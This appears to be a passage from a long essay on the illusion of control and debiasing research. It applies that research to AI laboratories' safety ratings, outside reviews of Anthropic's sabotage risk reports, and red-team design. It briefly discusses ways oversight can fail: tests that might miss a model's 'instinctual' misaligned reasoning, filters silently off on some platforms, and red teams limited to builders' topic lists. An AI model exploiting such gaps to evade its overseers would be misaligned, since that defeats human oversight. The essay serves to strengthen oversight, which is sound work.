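People might overrate a useless drug because they make too little effort or do not know what to look for. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) tested these explanations in three online experiments with about 200 people each. Participants treated 30 fictitious patients, and the recovery rate was 70% with or without the drug.

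In the first two experiments, some participants could earn a bonus of up to £2 on top of their £1 fee. They lost two pence of the bonus for each point their rating was from the correct answer of zero, so someone who rated the drug at 60 lost £1.20. Participants learned about the bonus just before giving their rating in one experiment, and before seeing any patients in the other, when they could still change how often they gave the drug.

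The bonus did not detectably lower ratings in either experiment. The data were more likely if the bonus had no effect than if it had one, by a factor of 6.4 in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second. Vinas and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence of no effect, and a small benefit remains possible. They suggest that participants already believed their way of judging the drug was right, so a reward gave them no reason to change it.

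In the third experiment, some participants read a short explanation of the mistake people usually make, with advice to compare recoveries with and without the drug. Those who read the explanation rated the useless drug about 0.4 standard deviations lower than those who did not. The effect was modest, but the explanation took far less time than a 90-minute lesson.

However, the participants who received the explanation also had to find out whether the drug worked, while the others had to heal as many patients as possible. Either the goal or the advice could have produced the improvement. Vinas and colleagues also conclude that the instructions helped only participants who believed they had plenty of the drug, because the effect was significant in that group but not among those who believed it was scarce. But the benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the experiment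 does not show that the instructions failed for those who believed the drug was scarce.

An AI company has both goals at once. The engineers who run a filter want to stop every dangerous answer, and they also need to know whether the filter is what stops those answers. If the change of goal is what reduced the bias in this experiment, it might help to give someone only the second task.

### Experience and repeated questions

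People might also correct the illusion on their own if they see enough cases. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) re-analysed an experiment in which participants saw 288 patients, several times the usual number. After every 48 patients, one group rated the drug and estimated how many of 100 new patients would recover with and without it. Another group answered these questions only at the end.

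After all 288 patients, the second group gave much the same answers as the first group had given after 48, so they had apparently learned little from the extra 240. In the group that answered repeatedly, ratings fell slightly on average. About 59% of the 75 people kept a stable illusion throughout, while the other 41% gradually lowered their ratings. The same two patterns appeared in two further studies, one of them with a nationally representative British sample.

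The researchers who ran the original experiment suggested that repeatedly asking people for both recovery rates teaches them to compare the two. But most people did not improve even with repeated questions, so a form asking a safety team for both failure rates would probably help some members and leave others as confident as before.

### Considering the opposite

A more general technique is to ask people why their first idea might be wrong. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty research for and against it. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help; as in the experiments with bonuses, good intentions were not enough. They became less biased when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

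In *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018) included the technique in a lesson for psychology students and then measured their illusion of control. The students first took a fake personality test that gave everyone the same vague description. On average, they rated the description's accuracy at around 80 out of 100.

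Participants then tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. People usually guess that the numbers must rise by two and try sets such as 10, 12, 14. The computer confirms that these fit, so people become surer of their guess, but it is wrong because any rising set fits. Someone trying to disprove their own guess might enter 1, 2, 7 and learn at once that the numbers need not rise by two. Giving a drug to nearly every patient is a similar error, since it produces only cases that could confirm that the drug works.

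The instructor explained both mistakes but did not teach the students to compare treated and untreated patients. Even so, in the drug task, the 47 students who had taken the lesson rated the useless drug 0.65 standard deviations lower than the 59 who had not. They also gave the drug less often, which seemed to explain the lower ratings.

The lesson had several parts, so the result does not show that considering the opposite would work alone. The lesson also did not make students more critical in general. They believed in the paranormal about as much as the other students did, except for beliefs about predicting the future. The questions about prediction covered horoscopes, which the instructor had used as an example.

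### Scored forecasts, premortems and accountability

Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, and such regular feedback could in principle correct overconfidence in other kinds of forecasting. The largest test was a tournament that Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues organised for a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events and received Brier scores. Some volunteers, chosen at random, were also given less than an hour of training in probability, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones.

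A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is useful but leaves most of the error. Both the trained and untrained forecasters saw their scores, so the comparison measures the benefit of training, not feedback. The volunteers also forecast events they could not influence, such as an election in another country, so better forecasts do not show that a person would judge her own influence more accurately.

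In a premortem, a method devised by Gary Klein, people who are about to carry out a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down the reasons. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and even then they can overcorrect. If a plan has an 80% chance of success and a premortem lowers people's estimate from 85% to 60%, their error grows from 5 points to 20. The experiment measured confidence in a hypothetical plan, so it can't show whether the premortem made anyone more accurate. A premortem can still be worthwhile because it may uncover a fault that the team can fix.

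Accountability means that people expect to explain their judgments to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on it in 1999 and found that it does not reliably reduce bias. It works best when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and when they do not know what their audience thinks. It also works best when the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already made up their minds tend to look for ways to defend themselves.

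An engineer has more reason to look for weaknesses in her own argument if she learns at the start of testing that an outside expert whose views she doesn't know will question her. Having to justify a risk rating to a manager who plainly wants to launch is an unhelpful form of accountability.

### Weighing a decision instead of planning it

People may be more realistic about their control before they decide on something than after they have started to plan it. In *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control* (2003), the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer looks back on two experiments on this idea that he and Ron Kinney published in 1989. Both used Alloy and Abramson's task with a button and a light.

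In the first experiment, participants had two such devices, and pressing had no effect on the lights with either one. One group had to find out which device gave them more success. The other group decided in advance when to use each device and then tried to turn on the lights as often as possible. When the lights came on often, only the second group greatly overestimated its control. But Gollwitzer was uneasy about this result because the first group's task required an accurate judgment. The third experiment by Vinas and colleagues has the same weakness.

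The second experiment separated the state of mind from the task. One group thought about a personal decision they had not yet made, such as whether to move out of their parents' home, and weighed the good and bad consequences. Another group took a project they had already decided on, listed five steps towards it, and planned when, where and how to take each one. A third group did neither. Everyone then did the same 40 rounds with a light that came on 75% of the time whether or not they pressed.

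People who had weighed a decision claimed very little control, significantly less than both other groups. Planners claimed the most. Among people who had weighed a decision, those whose decision mattered more to them also claimed less control. That fits the idea that thinking harder about a decision lowers claimed control more, though this result is only a correlation.

A later study repeated the second experiment with patients who had severe symptoms of depression. Those who weighed a decision reported as little control as those who did neither exercise, while those who planned reported a great deal. Weighing a decision could hardly lower estimates that were already low, but planning apparently produced an illusion of control in people who otherwise showed little of it.

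Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) acknowledged that pressing a button to turn on a light is a "highly artificial" test, so they also asked college students how likely they were to have a car accident, get divorced or be mugged. Weighing a decision made students see more risk than planning did, and those who did neither were usually in between. Weighing a decision also put students in a worse mood and gave them a lower opinion of themselves. The result does not show which group judged the risks correctly, since people can also overestimate risks.

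If these findings extend to AI companies, a team would judge a model's risks more realistically while deciding whether to release it than after starting to plan the launch. But the exercises came only minutes before the test, and nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of work.

Short exercises also need larger replications before anyone relies on them. A brief online course in mindfulness, which Ellen Langer defines as actively noticing new things, had seemed to substantially reduce a variety of cognitive biases. Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues could not reproduce the result in two preregistered studies with considerably larger samples, reported in *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*.

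### A course that improved answers but not behaviour

Even when people learn that they have no control, they may not change their behavior. In *Does learning about the mathematics of gambling change gambling behavior?*, Williams and Connolly (2006) followed 470 Canadian university students, 198 of whom took a statistics course that used gambling to teach probability. Five of the course's ten lectures on probability covered gambling odds, and the students played games such as roulette and blackjack in four practical classes. They also had a lecture on the false beliefs behind problem gambling. The other students took an ordinary statistics course or a course in history or sociology.

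Six months after the courses ended, 348 students answered the researchers' questionnaire again. Those from the gambling course had become better at calculating odds and at recognising false beliefs about gambling, including the illusion of control. Students from the ordinary statistics course had not improved. But the share of gambling-course students who had gambled in the previous six months barely changed, from 74.2% before the course to 73.8%. They also did not significantly reduce the time or money they spent gambling, or their gambling problems.

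Most students had little to cut back on, since the median gambler had spent $1 in the six months before the course. Some may have already known the odds and gambled for fun. But the 40 problem gamblers in the study did not change significantly either. The comparison between courses is less reliable because the researchers did not assign students at random, and students interested in gambling began to choose the special course. But that doesn't explain why the students' own gambling stayed the same after they had learned so much.

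Clark and Wohl call the study representative of research on gambling education, which has produced few trials and limited evidence of success. They suggest that the excitement of a game may override what people have learned about it.

The ring lesson did change behaviour, but only in a task where students had nothing to lose by behaving better. They could leave a fictitious patient untreated without giving up money or hearing complaints. An engineer who wants to test a model without one of its safeguards may need a week of work and permission from a hurried manager. She could explain perfectly why the comparison matters and still not run it. A trial for AI companies should therefore measure both how well staff explain the need for such comparisons and how many they run.

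### How the methods compare

None of these trials tested AI developers, and none tested professionals judging the effect of their own work. The volunteers in the forecasting tournament came closest, because they predicted real events over many months.

Another reason the training may not carry over to expert work is that, according to Martínez and colleagues, statistics training often fails to transfer to new kinds of problem unless it is extensive, and critical thinking skills rarely extend beyond the tasks in which people learn them. Engineers who run experiments for a living may also have a much weaker illusion to begin with than the 14-year-olds in whom a lesson halves it.

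| Method | Bias measured | People tested | Effect | Persistence | Transfer to expert work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on comparison conditions | Illusion of control over a useless drug | 62 adolescents; 287 and 1,668 school students | Halved ratings in the first trial; lower ratings in 72% and 74% of pairs in the others | 63% of pairs after six months | Untested; carried over to a new story |
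| Short written advice with a new goal | The same | 200 people online | Ratings about 0.4 standard deviations lower | Untested | Untested |
| Payment for accuracy | The same | 399 people online | None detected | Untested | Untested |
| Repeated questions about both rates | The same | 75 people in the first study | 41% gradually lowered their ratings | Untested | Untested |
| Lesson that included considering the opposite | The same | 106 psychology students | Ratings 0.65 standard deviations lower | Untested | Untested; paranormal beliefs mostly unchanged |
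| Training in probability, with scored forecasts | Errors in forecasts of world events | Thousands of volunteers | 6% to 11% more accurate | Found in each of four years | Real events, but not the forecasters' own work |
| Premortem | Confidence in a plan | 178 people | Lower confidence; accuracy unknown | Untested | Untested |
| Accountability | Various biases | Many separate experiments | Depends on the audience and the timing | Unclear | Unclear |
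| Weighing a decision | Illusion of control over a light | Two laboratory experiments | Less control claimed than after planning | Untested | Untested; also raised perceived everyday risks |
| Course on gambling mathematics | False beliefs about gambling, and gambling itself | 470 university students | Better answers, no less gambling | Better answers after six months | Untested; no change in real gambling |

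## Consequences for risk assessment in AI laboratories

An AI laboratory cannot rely on training to rid its staff of the illusion of control, but it can change how they reach and check safety judgments. Nobody has tested the procedures below on AI developers, so the case for each comes from experiments on other people, practice in other fields or reasoning alone.

| Procedure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
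| Measure a safeguard against the same model without it | Tested elsewhere | A lesson on such comparisons weakened the illusion in school students |
| Set release thresholds before seeing results | Borrowed | Preregistration in psychology |
| Record probabilities and score them later | Borrowed | Weather forecasting |
| Collect estimates separately from builders and outsiders | Only reasoned | Earlier experiments suggest that it helps only if outsiders see better evidence |
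| Search for reasons a safety argument may fail | Borrowed | Safety engineering |
| Calculate confidence in a whole safety case | Borrowed | Safety engineering, where many practitioners distrust it |
| Use language models as an expert panel | Tested elsewhere | 100 forecasting questions, none about safety claims |
| Publish outside reviews | Borrowed | Auditing |
| Require insurance | Borrowed | Other industries, with mixed results |

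### Measuring what a safeguard adds

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so they need to know what each one adds to the others. Suppose a laboratory asks four versions of a model the same 1,000 dangerous questions and counts how many get no dangerous answer from each version.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 100 | 800 |
| After safety training | 700 | 820 |

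The filter raises the success rate by 70 percentage points on the untrained model. It adds only 12 points on the trained model, which the company will release, because it mostly blocks questions that this model would have refused anyway. A team that quotes the 70-point figure therefore overestimates how much its filter protects the public, even though the measurement is correct.

The laboratory must also check that the filter is running. Each day, the laboratory could automatically send every platform a harmless test question that the filter should block. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, an answer to such a question would have exposed the fault within a day. But the company had not considered those platforms in its February report, so if the safety team had drawn up the list of platforms to test, it might have left them out. A list based on records of where people use the model would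 be safer.

### Fixing thresholds before the results

Suppose a laboratory will release a model only if its filter stops at least 95% of 400 new attacks. The filter stops 372, or 93%. The team reviews the 28 successful attacks and discards ten as unrealistic. The filter has now stopped 372 out of 390, or 95.4%, so the model passes. If the team had also reviewed the 372 failed attacks, it might have discarded a similar share of those, and the rate would have stayed at about 93%.

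The laboratory should therefore decide in advance which attacks count, how many to run and how many times the team may repeat the test. A filter that really stops 93% of attacks has a 29% chance of stopping at least 95 out of 100. If the team may try three times with new attacks and report the best result, the chance of reporting at least 95 rises to 64%.

Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it is to set rules for what counts as evidence of danger. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but objected that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would point to dangerous goals. Without such a standard, staff can explain away each case as it comes up.

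Anthropic has also reworded a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, since otherwise nobody would risk setting a strict one. A company that relaxes a rule could respect both points by reporting, for at least one release, whether its model passes under the old rule as well as the new one.

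### Scored probabilities and separate estimates

Staff can make a risk rating of "low" testable by assigning probabilities to claims that can soon be checked. For example, they might estimate a 90% chance that outside testers will fail to get past a filter within 30 days.

Scoring requires many such claims. If staff are right 80% of the time when they say 90%, the share of claims that hold in a set of 20 will typically vary by about 9 points by chance, enough to hide the 10-point error. In a set of 100, it will vary by about 4. A laboratory could collect 100 claims in a year by asking ten questions about each of ten tests. If only 70 of 100 claims made with 90% confidence hold, managers should treat the next such claim as roughly 70% likely. They can make this correction without knowing whether the cause is an illusion of control, weak tests or general optimism.

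The laboratory can look for the illusion of control itself by routinely making the earlier comparison between builders and outsiders. Before any discussion, the people who built a safeguard and people who had no part in it privately estimate the failure rate with and without it. Suppose both groups estimate 5% with the safeguard, but the builders estimate 40% without it and the outsiders 15%. The builders then think the safeguard lowers the failure rate by 35 percentage points, and the outsiders think by 10. A new test with the safeguard off could settle this disagreement, which averaging the estimates would hide.

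The outsiders may be the ones who are wrong. They also need evidence from cases without the safeguard, because observers in the drug experiments who saw the same lopsided records as the participants had equally strong illusions.

Readers would also learn more from individual estimates than from a single rating. Anthropic let a Claude model review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, and the model disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company". Readers cannot tell from this whether senior staff's estimates differed by a factor of two or a hundred.

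### Searching for defeaters

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that developers who write a safety case may be trying to show that their system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. A team might, without meaning to, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to bring it out. The researchers therefore recommend a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. Suppose a safety case states that a filter stops 95% of attacks, based on a company test. A defeater can take three forms:

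- evidence against the claim itself, such as a second test in which the filter stops only 60%
- a fault in the evidence, such as graders who marked dangerous answers as harmless
- a gap between the evidence and the claim, such as a test that used only amateur attackers.

Barrett and colleagues propose that the team first search its own argument for defeaters, using premortems and a checklist. Employees from elsewhere in the company then look for more, followed by outsiders. After each round, the team answers the objections or changes the system. Until the team has dealt with a defeater, it must treat the challenged claim, and every conclusion that depends on that claim, as unsupported.

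The checklist covers six cognitive biases, including overconfidence and groupthink, but not the illusion of control. This omission makes sense because the checklist was written for a safety case based on the claim that a model is too weak to cause harm even without safeguards. For a safety case that relies on safeguards, a laboratory should add a question about whether the results would have been just as good without a given safeguard.

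Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the opposite biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. As an example of its value, they cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Averaging developers' and critics' estimates cancels their opposing biases only if the biases are about equally strong. If developers overrate a safeguard by 10 points and critics underrate it by 30, the midpoint is 10 points too low. Critics are most useful when they produce an objection that someone can test. Their opposing motives also don't correct an illusion that comes from lopsided evidence, which both sides may share.

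### The arithmetic of a long argument

A safety case can be doubtful even if each of its claims looks solid. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of one, the argument that a company could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The company has one day to detect the attack, five to revise its safety case and one to shut the model down. Each step needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant. With the further assumption that there are no delays between the steps, the argument has seven components.

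If the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the confidence in the conclusion is their product. For an overall confidence of 95%, each component needs a confidence p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Each component must therefore be about 99.3% certain, which allows it roughly one chance in 137 of being wrong. If each is only 95% certain, the overall confidence is

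0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

A team that slightly overrates each component can therefore badly overrate the whole argument. If it assigns 99.3% confidence to each component when it should assign 95%, it will report 95% confidence in the conclusion when it should report 70%.

The components in this example are not independent, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. The same staff and budget might support all three steps, so one shortage could undermine all three. With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence could be anywhere from 65%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they all fail together or not at all. The laboratory would have to study what the components have in common to narrow this range.

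A company can be more confident in a conclusion if more than one argument supports it. But if two arguments rely on the same test, the second may add almost nothing, because a flaw in that test could undermine both. Two checks run by the same model may also fail together.

Every extra claim also lowers the total, so a team that spells out its assumptions perversely gets a worse figure than one that leaves them unstated. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. The developers of the method Barrett's team used recommend it for comparing arguments, not as an absolute measure of safety. A laboratory could use it to identify which doubtful claim most deserves another test, but should not treat a total of 95% as grounds for releasing a model.

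### Language models as the expert panel

Barrett and colleagues propose using a panel of language models to supply the probabilities for such a calculation. The panel follows the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the estimates came close enough together.

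The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended, partly because they were less extreme. But a well-calibrated panel can still be uninformative. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

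The researchers then asked the panel about possible defeaters in a safety case on cyberattacks. It gave a 67% chance that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure bias their tests. Repeated runs gave similar answers, typically within about 4 to 7 points, so the method is reproducible, but nobody has checked whether the answers are correct.

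Fifty copies of one model are also far from 50 independent experts, because they share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. If the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of n equally accurate estimates is only as precise as that of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the answers of 50 copies are equivalent to about two independent judgments. Showing the copies one another's answers may raise the correlation further. Models from several companies would probably be more independent, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

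A laboratory that asks its own model to review a risk assessment has a further problem. The Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's draft pointed out that it was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models. It still found useful defeaters in 24 minutes. It judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for completely removing an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Language models can evidently help to find objections, which people can then check, but their agreement with a rating should count for much less.

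### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public account of how a laboratory reaches its ratings. The company published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and a review by METR. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low but thought that the model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal.

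METR disagreed more strongly with the part of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic judged there was a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

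METR pointed out that the lowest answer available in the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%, which is not very low. They also read that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and they answered questions about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

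Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had wrongly counted a missing response as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on worrying answers can make a result more reassuring but not less, even if everyone is honest. To avoid this, Anthropic could have followed up with all 16 or a random selection.

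METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. In its review of the sabotage report, METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. If reviewers need it to support a rating, the rating was less certain at that point than it seems afterwards.

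These reviews had limited independence. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report, although it removed nothing. The several companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication, but METR still warned that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers how to select outside reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews should contain.

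### Auditors and insurers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to regular outside checks as part of an accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates they accepted in December.

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
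| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum standards for these controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline before anyone has examined a safeguard. Auditors who only check that a filter exists and that staff have signed the right forms would not detect an illusion of control. They would need to see how often the model fails with the filter off.

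Insurers would have a financial reason to ask developers how much they think a safeguard lowers the risk. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could correct for overconfidence among the founders of AI companies, particularly about catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. An insurer who thinks a safeguard lowers its yearly chance from 1.2% to 1% would take about $20 million off the annual premium. A developer who thinks the safeguard lowers it from 5% to 1% would expect $400 million off. To agree on a price, both would have to explain their estimates of the safeguard's effect.

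Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. He therefore proposes that the law require insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from a single specialised insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. Joint ownership would give the companies a reason to watch one another, since a disaster at one would cost the rest money. No company could meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

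Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The bigger problem is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so they could misjudge a safeguard as badly as its developers. They also have no reason to charge for damage beyond what they would have to pay.

### What the checks cost

METR began its review of the February report on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished versions on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. A company that waited that long before every release would lose money and could leave users with an older model that has worse safeguards. It could reduce the delay by giving reviewers access during testing and reserving the longest reviews for models with new dangerous abilities.

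Excluding builders from the assessment would lose their knowledge. In its review of the sabotage report, METR dropped or softened several objections after Anthropic privately explained details of its training and tests. METR also said it lacked the expertise to judge whether the automation of AI research is a good early warning for fields such as biological weapons. Builders should therefore supply evidence and answer questions even if someone else decides the rating.

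Outsiders also make mistakes. In METR's trial of programming tools, the machine-learning experts who did none of the work forecast the results less accurately than the programmers did. A reviewer who gains a reputation by finding faults may also exaggerate them. Laboratories should score outside reviewers' predictions the same way as their own staff's.

Checks that only lower confidence will cause needless caution when developers do have control. Suppose a laboratory subtracts 15 points from every estimate of how many attacks a safeguard stops. If a weak safeguard stops 60% and its builders estimate 75%, the corrected figure is right. But if a strong one stops 95% and its builders estimate 90%, the corrected figure is 75%, and the laboratory may hold back a model that is safe to release. This case is plausible because people tended to underrate strong control in the earlier experiments. The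 laboratory should base its corrections on how past estimates for similar safeguards compared with measured results, and raise an estimate when its staff have been too cautious in the past.

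## Consequences for red-team design

A red team is supposed to expose false confidence, but a badly designed one can add to it. Suppose engineers build a filter against 40 dangerous topics, give a red team the list and ask it to test the filter. The red team tries 300 attacks on those topics, and all of them fail. The engineers have seen 300 more cases in which the filter was on and nothing went wrong. But if the filter has a gap, it probably concerns a topic that was not on the list, and the red team did not test any of those.

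Testers who return to the same company's models year after year may narrow their search because they remember what worked last time. The red team should repeat a sample of its attacks with the filter off to see whether the model would have refused them anyway.

### Tests that a program should pass

Ordinary software testing has a similar problem. Someone testing a date-of-birth form will enter several valid dates and may never try 31 February. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which participants of varying expertise tended to test only what the written specification said the program should do. Expertise and a more complete specification only partly reduced this tendency. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports that testers run about four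 times as many tests meant to show that a program works as tests that challenge it.

Deadlines seem to strengthen testers' tendency to favour cases that match the specification. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated an earlier experiment three times and pooled the results. Testers again showed this tendency, and it was stronger under time pressure, although the original experiment had not detected that effect.

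Software testers know that preconceptions are a problem but see them more readily in other people. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm surveyed 60 practitioners for *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*. They found that 87% thought preconceptions were a cause for concern in testing, while 70% accepted that preconceptions influenced their own work. Thirty-five said that a quarter or less of their tests were "negative", meaning tests that challenge the program, and another eight didn't know the share.

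Favouring tests that should pass may let faults through, though it is sometimes reasonable, since a program that fails at its main task is useless. Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, gave 88 software staff and students reasoning puzzles, including the 2, 4, 6 task described earlier. At one telecommunications company, developers who tended to look for confirmation also wrote code with more defects. This does not show that the bias caused the defects, because people who reason well may simply be better programmers. People skilled at reasoning and testing hypotheses showed less bias, regardless of their experience. A laboratory might therefore choose red-team members by how they search for errors in a trial task rather than by seniority.

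None of these studies tested AI red teams, whose members are told to break things and may have less of this bias. They can still pick up the bias by working from the builders' list of topics. Salman and colleagues suggest automating tests of the specified behaviour so that people can concentrate on what the specification leaves out. An AI laboratory could similarly automate all known attacks and keep its red team's time for new ones.

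### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the testers comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The law required each plant to hire an auditor to measure its pollution. Plants could compare auditors before choosing one, and auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

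The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 that other plants paid on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

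Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
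| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore does not fully explain the improvement. The old system already barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, so rotating testers is evidently not enough if the company still chooses and pays them.

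The comparison with AI has several limits. The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve without the higher pay or the repeated measurements. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Red teams have no standard way to measure how safe a model is, and if a second team finds nothing, that does not prove the first team wrong.

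The largest difference is that many of the auditors apparently made up their readings, while a red team may sincerely overrate a filter. Independent pay might not correct a sincere mistake, but repeated tests could expose both honest and dishonest errors.

### Assigned and real dissent

A company might instead ask one of its own staff to argue that the model is unsafe. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared such devil's advocates with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The researchers had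 written the same arguments in advance for both cases.

When the participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, while those who had faced real dissent thought more broadly. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking. She adds that a challenge to a unanimous majority can free people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong.

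These experiments measured what people thought about, not whether they judged a risk correctly. They also matter less for red teams than for committees, because a dangerous answer from a model is evidence whether or not the tester sincerely expected to get one. Sincerity matters more when people have to interpret an ambiguous result, such as a partly dangerous answer.

The private estimates recommended earlier could help a laboratory find real dissenters. If most people expect the filter to stop 95% of attacks and two expect 60%, those two should join the meeting to interpret the results.

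### What a clean result can show

Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

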